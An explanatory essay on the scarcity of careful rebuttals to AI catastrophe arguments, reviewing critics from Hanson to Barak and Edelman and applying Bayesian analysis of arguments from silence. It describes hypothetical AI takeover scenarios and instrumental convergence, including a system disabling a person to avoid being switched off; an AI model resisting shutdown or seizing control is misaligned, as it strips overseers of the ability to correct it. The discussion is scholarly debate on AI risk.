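# Why arguments for AI catastrophe get few careful rebuttals, and what that shows

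## What is the imbalance, and what counts as a careful rebuttal?

Some researchers and writers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. They have argued this since the early 2000s, at first mostly in online essays and papers from small institutes, and later in books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Others think there is almost no danger. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who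 puts it at effectively zero.

People worried about AI catastrophe have written far more about the risk than doubters have. Doubters have given many interviews and published many opinion pieces, but few have gone through the argument and shown where it fails. A reader can study how much to infer about AI from that scarcity without first settling whether catastrophe is likely.

### The argument in three steps

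An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced AI may cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Many versions exist. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) briefly outlines the usual one, which she drew from her reading and from conversations with people who work on the problem. A "superhuman" system, in her usage, need only be somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

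The outline begins with the claim that superhuman systems will probably have goals. Goal-directed systems are commercially valuable because their owners can give them an objective and leave the planning to them. Training may also produce such systems even if nobody intends it. And a system with conflicting preferences has some reason to make them consistent, so a weakly goal-directed system may become strongly goal-directed.

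The next claim is that these goals will probably be bad for people, "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". Nobody knows how to specify what humans want, and on this view a goal that comes close may still lead to a worthless future. Nearly any ambitious goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, a thesis called instrumental convergence. Bad goals can also look good for a while. A system built only to maximize a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to do great harm. Even if people settled on a safe goal, training might leave the system with a different one.

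The last claim is that such systems could take control of the future. They might do it quickly, through new technology or a cycle in which AI builds better AI, or slowly, because the more intelligent party gains money and influence more easily. Any one of these routes would be enough for the argument.

Each of the three claims is a matter of probability, and this affects what a critic has to show. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance of a bad outcome by this path would then be 12.5%. A critic who brought one of the claims down to 10% would cut the total to 2.5%, a large reduction that would still leave some people worried. After listing many gaps in the argument, Grace concluded that the risk was a reasonable concern, and that she did not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

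The outline also omits the physicist Michael Nielsen's argument, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), that the basic danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer, including on people who want to build terrible weapons. He writes that many readers find a rogue machine implausible and wrongly dismiss the whole risk for that reason. A complete refutation of Grace's three steps would not refute Nielsen's argument.

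### Two complaints about the same record

Proponents complain that nobody has answered them. Now they often complain that critics repeat points that were answered years ago. In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate, and Pinker replied that such debates are confrontational and a poor way to find the truth. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) then responded to Pinker's arguments one at a time. Among other things, Alexander complained that Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would make further large gains, and had kept the same view of intelligence as each new generation of models made the gains he had doubted.

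Doubters look at the same books and conclude that only believers bother to write. A person who finds the argument absurd will seldom spend years refuting it when there is other work to do. The machine learning researcher David Krueger made a related point in 2019 in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*. He thought that many of his colleagues dismissed the risk because they had never seriously considered it. He added that in some sense they might be right not to, since everyone has limited attention and most strange ideas don't deserve it.

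Observers who are not simply making one of these complaints have noticed the gap too. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) says he spent several months reading about the subject and was somewhat surprised to find no work of comparable depth arguing that the risks are ordinary and manageable. He suspected that "the sky is not falling" is an unpromising subject for a serious book. In academic philosophy, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the same asymmetry, with plenty of criticism in the media but hardly any in scholarly publications.

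### Four tests for a rebuttal

A careful rebuttal of an argument for AI catastrophe is a published reply that states a strong version of the argument, names the premise it rejects, gives reasons for rejecting it, and responds to the best-known counterarguments. A rebuttal can be careful even if it is short or wrong.

Critics have a fair objection to the demand that they answer a strong version of the argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text to respond to. They chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to a canonical case. That was sensible, though refuting one book does not refute better versions found elsewhere. It seems reasonable to ask critics to address a version that informed proponents would accept as their own, but not the strongest version anyone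 might ever devise.

Naming the premise a rebuttal rejects matters because dismissals can hide very different disagreements. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) reports that when other philosophers confidently dismiss the risk, it is usually unclear whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it is not. Those positions call for different replies. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss an objection to a specific step, the inference from seeking power to destroying humanity. A state can seek power without obliterating its rivals because it may give some weight to the welfare of their people, and an AI might seek power in the same limited way.

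In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why a rebuttal must also address the replies already made to it. He describes a debate as having layers: the arguments that first come to mind, the common replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky. His main point was that an AI could not want to kill anyone unless it had wants, and he thought it far from clear that it would have any. The recording never appeared, and Gowers suspects this was partly because he had offered little beyond the arguments that first come to mind.

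Here is an invented dismissal:

> Computers do what people program them to do. Machines that turn on their makers belong in films, and if one ever misbehaves we can pull the plug. Meanwhile, biased software is harming real people today.

The passage gives reasons, but its writer never states the argument, so a reader cannot tell whether the writer doubts that AI systems will have goals, that the goals will be bad, or that the systems could prevail. The writer also doesn't mention the familiar answer to the remark about the plug, which is that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to prevent its own shutdown. The harm done by biased software doesn't contradict any step of the argument. The example is realistic, since in Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

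An invented rebuttal might run like this:

> Proponents argue that superhuman systems with bad goals would gain control of the future, quickly or gradually. I accept that these systems will have goals and that some will be bad, but I deny that intelligence would win them control. Whoever has legal title and physical access controls power stations, factories and armies, and people start with both. Proponents usually reply that a clever system would talk people into giving these up. But it would have to persuade many rival institutions before any one of them raised the alarm, and I know of no evidence that persuasion works on that scale.

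This rebuttal passes all four tests in about a hundred words, though it may still be mistaken. A proponent could respond that nobody needs persuading, because companies and governments will hand over access voluntarily when they benefit from doing so. That response would take the debate to its next stage, with both sides knowing what they disagree about.

Some real texts fall in between. Grace's essay names its targets and argues against them in detail, but she wrote it before reviewing other people's arguments, so it only partly meets the last test.

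### Replies, good replies and disagreement

People who discuss the imbalance tend to confuse the number of replies, their quality, and the number of experts who disagree with the argument, which can vary independently. A field may contain hundreds of short dismissals and almost no careful rebuttals, which is roughly what Swoboda and colleagues found when they compared the media with the journals. More recently, some critics have written at length, including Pinker (2026), who published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* in November. But a long reply isn't necessarily a good one. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lists Pinker among the responsible sceptics about imminent superintelligence and broadly sympathizes with them, but he knows of no reason for scepticism that he considers a knockdown argument.

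Surveys are needed to measure the extent of disagreement, because published rebuttals come only from people who chose to write. Grace and other researchers surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The rest gave a lower chance.

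Even the word "disagree" needs careful use. In Field's sample, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Someone in that group could sincerely sign either a statement dismissing the risks or one warning about them, depending on the wording.

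### Who counts as an expert

An unconvinced expert is someone with research experience in AI or a relevant field who thinks the risk is very small or the arguments for it are weak. People disagree about which fields are relevant.

Machine learning researchers have an obvious claim to expertise because they build the systems, but many of them don't know the argument well. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten answered. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Proponents can take this as evidence that doubters haven't studied the argument, but the same pattern would appear if people mainly read about dangers they already fear.

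AI safety researchers know the arguments, and they disagree sharply with their colleagues. On a five-point scale, where five meant strong agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The comparison rests on about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme. A more general problem is that people often enter the field because the argument has already persuaded them.

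Readers could also defer to professional forecasters, who at least have a record of past predictions, but that record is mixed on AI. Williams recalls that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with proven success at prediction, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system reached that score in July 2025. The forecast was about AI's abilities rather than the risk of catastrophe, but the miss makes it harder to defer to forecasters on that risk.

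Philosophers can also claim relevant expertise, because parts of the argument depend on what follows from having a goal or wanting power. Gowers agrees with Jacob Tsimerman, the founder of a new mathematical institute for AI safety, that mathematicians have the right sort of training to contribute too. Gowers says he is no expert on the subject and joined the institute's advisory panel because he does not know how worried he ought to be.

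It may be better to assess expertise claim by claim than person by person. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) takes this approach to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who warned on television that humanity might not survive five years. Marcus accepts Coxon as a witness to what people inside those companies think, but regards some of his other statements as outside his expertise. The steps in Grace's outline also call for different kinds of expertise. A machine learning researcher is well placed to judge whether training produces systems with goals, but economists, historians and security specialists are at least as well placed to judge whether clever systems could take power from governments and armies. No profession covers the whole argument, so a report that "most experts" reject it is of little use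 unless readers know which experts reject which step.

### How much an absence can show

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds it should have afterwards.

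Suppose a customer phones a restaurant to find out whether it has closed for the night, and nobody answers. If a closed restaurant misses 90% of calls and an open one misses 20%, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.2, or 4.5. A customer who began with even odds should now put the odds that the restaurant is closed at 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. But if the staff ignore the phone whenever they are busy, so that an open restaurant misses 80% of calls, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the probability to 53%. The customer then learns almost nothing from the unanswered call.

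Careful rebuttals of the AI risk argument are scarce, and people disagree about whether that is evidence that the argument is sound. Proponents who treat it as evidence assume that experts would have taken the trouble to refute a weak argument, so the scarcity is much more likely if the argument is sound than if it is weak. Doubters assume that experts leave most weak arguments alone, so the scarcity is about equally likely either way. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often experts publish careful replies to arguments they believe are wrong.

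## How one-sided was the written record before 2023?

By the end of 2022, critics outside the AI safety community had published dozens of replies to AI risk arguments, but only one or two passed all four tests for a careful rebuttal. Many of the others disputed how soon powerful AI would arrive, which is not a step in Grace's outline. Seven of the best-known replies, leaving aside Steven Pinker's, are fairly representative. The seven exclude work by people close to the safety community, such as Holden Karnofsky, Ben Garfinkel and Grace, who wrote some of the most careful criticism of the period.

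### Hanson and the sudden takeoff

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else, an event they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson wrote 27 of the 55 main posts, Yudkowsky wrote 25, and two guests wrote the rest.

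Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that secretly uses its tools to build better tools until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools. But his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came to dominate any industry. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. He saw no reason why this would be different for an AI working alone.

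Hanson estimated that an AI would have to multiply its capability by more than 10<sup>20</sup> to go from unimportance to ruling the world, and he understood Yudkowsky to expect this within about a week. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might take years to reach a critical point, and that a takeoff lasting two years would still support his argument. He added that human thinking has many visible flaws, so an AI could go well beyond people just by correcting them. Hanson replied that seeing a flaw doesn't mean knowing how to build something better, since he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

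This exchange passes all four tests, though Hanson rejected only one premise. Someone who agreed with him could still expect AI systems with bad goals to gain power gradually. He also wasn't entirely an outsider, since he was a research associate at the Oxford institute that Nick Bostrom directed. His picture of how innovation spreads has held up fairly well so far, as several companies now compete with broadly similar systems.

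In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson said that human-level AI was at least a century away and that experienced researchers agreed nobody was close. A century now looks far too long, since general-purpose models already write software and prove new theorems.

In the same interview Hanson complained of "very little engagement" with his criticisms. He thought proponents had stopped answering serious critics once they had funding, and preferred to respond to offhand remarks by famous people. Yudkowsky had engaged early on, and his later technical report on the disputed question fills about 150 pages of the book. But by 2019 the argument had changed. Hanson had recently criticized the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's version, which he took to be about agents failing to serve the people they work for. He objected that economists had not found this problem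 to be worse with smarter agents. Christiano replied that this was not his argument, which baffled Hanson.

### Etzioni's survey

By 2015 the two sides were publishing competing lists of researchers. The writer Ramez Naam collected researchers who doubted the risks in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), and Scott Alexander responded with a list of worried ones in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. One of Naam's doubters was Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who said that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". Etzioni was disputing a specific premise there, but his better-known article, published in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016, relied on a survey instead.

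In 2016, Etzioni asked fellows of a leading AI society when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people (41%) replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

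The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. In a survey Bostrom had used, more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. Bostrom had also written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

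Etzioni responded by apologizing for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not defend the inference that AI poses little danger because superintelligence is far off. His survey respondents' forecasts have not been proved wrong, since the ten years have passed without superintelligence, but they were never evidence about the risk.

### Chollet and Brooks

François Chollet, the creator of a popular machine learning library, made a more direct attack in a long 2017 blog essay. He denied that an AI could set off an intelligence explosion by designing ever better AIs. One of his reasons was a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

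Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, he wrote, but the real world is full of patterns. He illustrated this with an old rule for predicting flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so four heads in a row raise it from 1/2 to 5/6. If the coin is fair, the rule doesn't improve predictions. But it can learn any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads 73%. People are more general still, because they also notice sequences such as alternating heads and tails.

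Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on this point. Chollet also observed that AI systems were extremely specialized, in tasks such as playing Go or classifying images. That was true in 2017, but a single model can now do a wide range of intellectual work. Chollet's essay was still one of the more serious replies, and Yudkowsky credited him with keeping mostly to the arguments. Chollet had asked on Twitter whether receiving only "braindead arguments and insults" in response confirmed that he was right, or merely reflected who argues online.

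The same year, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published an essay on seven common errors in predicting AI. He thought that people see a machine do one thing well and wrongly assume it has the wider competence a person would have. He also doubted that a machine clever enough to subvert human society could fail to understand the harm it was doing. Russell responded in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine might understand the harm and still have no reason to avoid it. Brooks relied heavily on the gap between narrow and general ability, which has since shrunk a great deal.

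### From LeCun to Barak and Edelman

Yann LeCun's objection is about AI's motives, so progress in its abilities does not settle it. In a Facebook post quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), LeCun wrote that evolution gave people their drives to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into machines. He thought engineers would have to be both extremely talented and extremely careless to make a robot that destroyed everything in its path to fetch coffee.

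In 2019 he restated this view in a short magazine article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, and a dispute followed on Facebook. Russell answered with an example of instrumental convergence, in which a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee disables a person who might switch it off. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, pressed him to address the point. LeCun said that designers would add safeguards to the robot's objectives. Within a few comments they had identified a real disagreement about whether people could specify adequate safeguards, but nobody turned the thread into a full paper.

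Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) received less attention from proponents. Mitchell, a computer scientist, described four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts, including the idea that intelligence can exist apart from a body, emotions and culture. The paper was mainly about forecasts. The breadth of current models has weakened her claim that progress on narrow tasks is little evidence of progress towards general ability. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey of sceptical objections, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), cites her in a two-word footnote about difficulty.

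The most careful reply after Hanson's appeared in November 2022, when the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman published a long essay on whether AI could take over by out-planning people. They doubted it could, arguing that distant events are so hard to predict that extra intelligence brings little advantage in long-range strategy, and that people would have AI tools of their own. Barak (2017), *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, had already rejected Chollet's view that scientific progress was not accelerating, and had conceded a "nontrivial chance" that people would create a technology that eventually destroyed them. But he thought it no more useful to treat algorithms as a new species than to treat the weather as a god.

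Barak and Edelman expected AI to be strongest at tasks with short-term goals. Companies have since built agents that work alone for many hours. This weakens that part of their case, but it doesn't show that such agents could outmanoeuvre governments.

| Reply | Form and length | Premise it rejects | The four tests | Answer from proponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008 | 27 blog posts | One AI could quickly outgrow the rest of the world | Passes all four | 25 posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, then a long report |
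| Etzioni, 2016 | Short magazine article | Superintelligence is near, which Bostrom had not assumed | Gives a reason but misstates the argument | Dafoe and Russell, the same year |
| Chollet, 2017 | Long blog essay | Intelligence is general and can rapidly improve itself | Passes in part, with little on standard answers | Point-by-point reply from MIRI |
| Brooks, 2017 | Long magazine essay | General AI will come soon and suddenly | Passes in part, with little on standard answers | Russell, in his 2019 book |
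| LeCun, 2019 | Short article and online comments | Capable systems will tend to resist shutdown | Passes most, but only across scattered comments | Russell and Bengio, in the same thread |
| Mitchell, 2021 | Short academic paper | General AI is near, and intelligence needs no body or culture | Gives reasons, but mainly about forecasts | Footnote in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy |
| Barak and Edelman, 2022 | Long blog essay | AI could out-plan people who have AI tools | Passes all four, or nearly | Online comments |

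### The rest of the shelf

Academic journals carried more criticism than this table shows. Yampolskiy's references include two sceptical three-page pieces from a single 2017 issue of *Communications of the ACM* and a 33-page response to Bostrom by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) tested Bostrom's philosophical assumptions by distinguishing an individual's intelligence from the wider ability to solve problems with technology. Few people outside the field have heard of these papers.

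Proponents had written far more than critics. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, described the earlier literature as mostly conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books, and judged that Bostrom had substantially raised the standard. Russell's book followed in 2019. The philosopher David Thorstad lists other defences of the idea that AI could rapidly surpass people, by writers from I. J. Good in the 1960s to David Chalmers in the 2010s, along with a special journal issue and several collections of essays. People also wrote thousands of posts on online forums such as LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded.

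Some of these volumes included sceptics, so counting each whole book as a defence makes the record look more one-sided than it was. The 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, for example, included a chapter by Theodore Modis on why the singularity cannot happen and another that called belief in it a matter of faith.

### A catalogue compiled by a believer

The fullest list of objections comes from Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%. In 2021 he answered 35 objections, sorted into six groups, and listed 25 more for later work. He found them in books, journals, tweets, Facebook posts and a website's comments section. One came from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. The largest group contains 13 technical objections, such as the claim that people can always turn an AI off. Many others would not weaken the argument for catastrophe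 even if they were true. For instance, some critics complained that safety researchers do not write code, and others complained that talk of danger might threaten research funding.

Most of his answers take only a few sentences, even when the objection deserves more. The blogger Alexander Kruel had argued that AI systems have to survive research and market competition, which favour products that understand what people mean. Yampolskiy replied that almost all existing software shows how poor that process is. His reply has some force, but bad software has not caused a catastrophe, so Kruel's objection needed a fuller answer. Yampolskiy also declined to describe several arguments from a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, saying that their joking names, such as "Emus", gave an idea of their quality. Other proponents had already replied to that talk in detail.

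In the later version, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cited more than 130 sources and sorted the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which left no category for a correct objection. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, had argued that doomsday scenarios require a long series of conditions, and that the failure of any one would prevent the disaster. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy called this incorrect because AI already does harm and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. But present harm does not show that every condition for extinction will hold. A stronger reply would have been that several separate routes lead to catastrophe. They also drew sceptical claims from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who gave a 90% chance that things would go well by default, so their sources include insiders as well as outside critics.

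The campaign group PauseAI then shortened the survey further in *Rebutting skeptical arguments about AI existential risks*, which has six headings with a few sentences for each side. Readers who start there get every objection in a proponent's paraphrase and cannot look up who made it, because no sceptic is named.

Yampolskiy acknowledged that he was biased because he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished. His catalogue is good evidence that there were many objections and that at least some proponents had read them, but much weaker evidence of how good the objections were. Someone who is sure the objections fail may record them in forms that are easy to answer, and may pad the list with silly ones.

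### What a count can show

The claim that nobody replied is false, as these numbers show. But Etzioni, Brooks and Mitchell wrote mainly about how far away advanced AI was, and few people examined whether it could defeat governments and armies.

But counting works cannot establish which side had the better case, because many of them share a premise. If Hanson was right that no AI could outgrow the world on its own, then every book and post that relied on a sudden takeoff has the same flaw. Likewise, fast progress since 2022 has weakened all the sceptics' objections that AI was too distant to worry about. It has weakened LeCun's point about motives and Barak and Edelman's point about planning much less, and readers can judge those only by working through the arguments.

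## What can be inferred from an argument that nobody has answered?

A reader without the time or training to work through arguments about AI risk may still hope to learn something from how few careful rebuttals the arguments have received. Historians and philosophers have studied inferences from silence in other settings, and their methods help show how much these inferences depend on the habits of the people who stay silent.

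### A method from ancient history

An argument from silence is an inference that something is false because someone we would expect to mention it, if it were true, did not. Historians use it when a writer fails to mention an event. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains an analysis of such arguments that the philosopher Timothy McGrew published in 2014. If the event did happen, historians can read about it today only if the writer noticed it, the writer then recorded it, and the record survived. Multiplying the chances of these three steps gives the chance that historians would have a report.

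If each of the three steps has a 0.9 chance, the product is about 0.73, and a historian who began with even odds should conclude from silence that there is a 79% chance the event never happened. If each step has a 0.67 chance, the product is only 0.30, and the historian's estimate should be 59%. Two-thirds sounds respectable for any one step, so people can easily overlook how weak the combined inference is.

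McGrew's examples suggest that the second step, recording, is the weakest. *8 Examples of the Weaknesses of the Argument from Silence* (2022), a Christian blog post that draws on McGrew's article, lists several omissions by well-placed writers. Pliny the Younger described the eruption of Vesuvius in two letters without mentioning that it destroyed Pompeii and Herculaneum. The annals of Bergen in Norway recorded other fires but left out a major one from about 1225–30, which archaeologists later found. Eusebius wrote a biography of the emperor Constantine without mentioning the killings of Constantine's wife and son, which McGrew guesses a Christian writer would have struggled to excuse.

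### The same sum for AI risk

To adapt the method, we can call an AI risk argument sound if its claims are about as probable as its proponents think. The figures below are purely illustrative, and they are not probabilities of catastrophe, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion.

Suppose the argument is flawed. A reader will see a careful rebuttal only if experts notice the argument (say a 0.75 chance), find the flaw (0.8) and write it up where the reader will see it (0.5). The chance of all three is 0.30, so the reader has a 0.70 chance of seeing no rebuttal. If the argument is sound, someone may still publish a careful but mistaken rebuttal, so let the chance of seeing none be 0.9. Seeing no rebuttal is then about 1.29 times as likely if the argument is sound as if it is flawed (0.9 divided by 0.7). A reader who began with a 10% probability that the argument was sound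 (odds of 1 to 9) would raise it to 12.5% (odds of 1 to 7) after seeing no rebuttal.

The result depends heavily on the last step. If every expert who found a flaw published it where the reader would see it, the chance of a rebuttal would be 0.60, and silence would raise the probability to 20%. Each reason experts have for not writing lowers the chance of a rebuttal, but higher stakes should raise it, so silence since 2023 may be more informative than silence before then.

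Experts' silence can also count against an argument. Physicists seldom reply to amateurs who send them a theory of everything, and a better theory would get more attention, including more criticism. If experts leave 90% of flawed arguments unanswered but only 60% of sound ones, silence lowers the probability that an argument is sound from 10% to about 7%.

| Assumption | Chance of silence if sound | Chance of silence if flawed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of soundness, starting from 10% |
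|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the flaws found reach the reader | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 12.5% |
| All of the flaws found reach the reader | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.25 | 20% |
| Experts ignore flawed arguments more often | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 7% |
| The reader relies on a proponent's account | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 11% |

The last row adapts Milstead's main example. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that the early bishop Papias did not know John's Gospel, because the later historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned it. This argument relies on both Papias and Eusebius noticing, recording and leaving a record that survived, so the calculation has six steps. Milstead's charitable estimates for these steps multiply to about 0.04, which makes Eusebius's silence almost no evidence that Papias did not know the Gospel.

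A reader who hears from a proponent that nobody has refuted the argument is in a similar position. The row assumes that the proponent passes on 40% of the rebuttals the reader could otherwise have seen. That cuts the chance of hearing about a rebuttal from 0.30 to 0.12 if the argument is flawed, and from 0.10 to 0.04 if it is sound.

Many experts could find a flaw in an argument without any of them publishing it, because they may all have the same reason to stay quiet. Careful replies may earn no credit in their field, or everyone may assume that someone else will write one. These shared reasons make it less likely that at least one expert will publish than if each decided independently. If 200 people had found the flaw and each had an independent 1% chance of writing it up, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87%.

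The sums also assume that nobody replied, but Hanson, Barak and Edelman, and a few others published careful replies. A reader who knows of those replies has to judge whether they are right, which the sums can't show.

### What a silent person wants

Eusebius's omission looks different from Bergen's because Eusebius had a motive to mention what he left out. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) propose in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* that people often say nothing because what they would like to say is untrue and they are reluctant to lie. If someone accused of infidelity doesn't deny it, the silence is damaging because the person obviously wants to.

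Young and colleagues turned this idea into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. It includes the direction and strength of a person's bias, the pressure on them to be accurate, and whether they know the truth. In the model, people with a strong bias will lie for their side when the pressure is low, but when the pressure is high they speak only if they believe what they want to say. Unbiased people report what they believe, if they have a belief.

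How much a person's silence supports a claim depends heavily on their expertise. Suppose four things each have an 80% chance of being true: the person has a strong bias, any bias they have is against the claim, they are under pressure to be accurate, and they know the truth. In the model, their silence raises the probability of the claim from 50% to about 68%. If the chance that they know the truth is only 20%, the probability rises only to about 53%, because ignorance would also explain their silence.

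In the first experiment, 325 British participants read eight dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of the governing party. The question came either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. It was either whether the reforms had made the nation wealthier or whether they had worsened its debt. Another 49 people estimated the politician's bias, knowledge and pressure to be accurate. Using those estimates, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in average answers across the dialogues.

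The second experiment fitted the model less well. Participants read about an employee who would not say whether a colleague had misbehaved. Under the model, if the employee was the colleague's enemy, his silence should have counted most when he was well informed and at an official inquiry. Instead, participants gave it more weight when he was poorly informed or at a party. Young and colleagues suspected that participants expected some loyalty between co-workers, but they had not found a version of the model that reproduced the results.

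Both experiments measured how people interpret silence, which may differ from what silence indicates. Still, the model gives proponents of AI risk arguments a better case than the mere fact that nobody has replied. Many AI researchers presumably want the public to believe that their work is safe. If they are experts and still don't publish a careful rebuttal, perhaps they don't have one they believe. The model also predicts that they would criticize the argument more in the media than in journals, because journals require more accuracy than interviews. Swoboda and colleagues found this pattern.

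However, an interview takes an hour, while a paper may take months to write. The model doesn't account for this time, so it would classify a busy researcher as evasive. It also assumes that people have been asked a direct question, but most AI researchers have never had to answer one about instrumental convergence.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

People make a related inference whenever they assume that important news would have reached them. An Illinois Times columnist writes that a sports fan who worries that a team will trade its star player can reasonably take the absence of news to mean that it hasn't happened yet. But the columnist's friend refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, because he assumed he would have heard about it. Poverty had in fact fallen that much, but it received relatively little news coverage.

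The fan has what the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls epistemic coverage, and the friend lacked it. In *Relying on Others* (2010), Goldberg gives five conditions for it. Some source in the community must report on the subject, it must reliably discover and report the relevant facts, and it must have had enough time to do so. The person must not have heard any such report, and must be someone who would have heard one if it had been made.

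*The epistemology of absence-based inference* sets a condition for inferring something from missing evidence. For most facts of the relevant kind, the person must have evidence from the source if and only if the fact is true. By that standard, a reader could infer something from missing rebuttals only if experts carefully rebutted most flawed arguments of this kind and few sound ones.

Sports reporters come close to the standard because finding out about trades is their job and they can confirm one by phoning a club. No group has the job of finding and publishing flaws in the argument for AI risk. Twenty years should be long enough to find a flaw in the oldest versions, but proponents have kept revising the argument, as Hanson discovered when he criticized Christiano's version.

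Doubters can also rely on coverage. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, discusses how it can justify dismissing a surprising claim with very little debate. A doubter might reason that if AI were likely to kill everyone, the people who build it would have said so by now. This reasoning became much harder to maintain after the extinction statement of May 2023.

### Must experts answer bad objections?

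The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argued in 2025 that the public can trust experts only if it sees them answer objections, including bad ones. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) sets out this reasoning and rejects it.

Joshi starts from an argument by Ava Thomas Wright, who developed an idea of John Stuart Mill's. Wright argues that most people cannot assess scientific evidence themselves, so they can know scientific claims only by trusting experts. To trust experts reasonably, people need assurance that the experts can answer any objection that might undermine their conclusions. Most people can't tell which objections those are, so Wright concludes that no objection should be censored, even a bad one.

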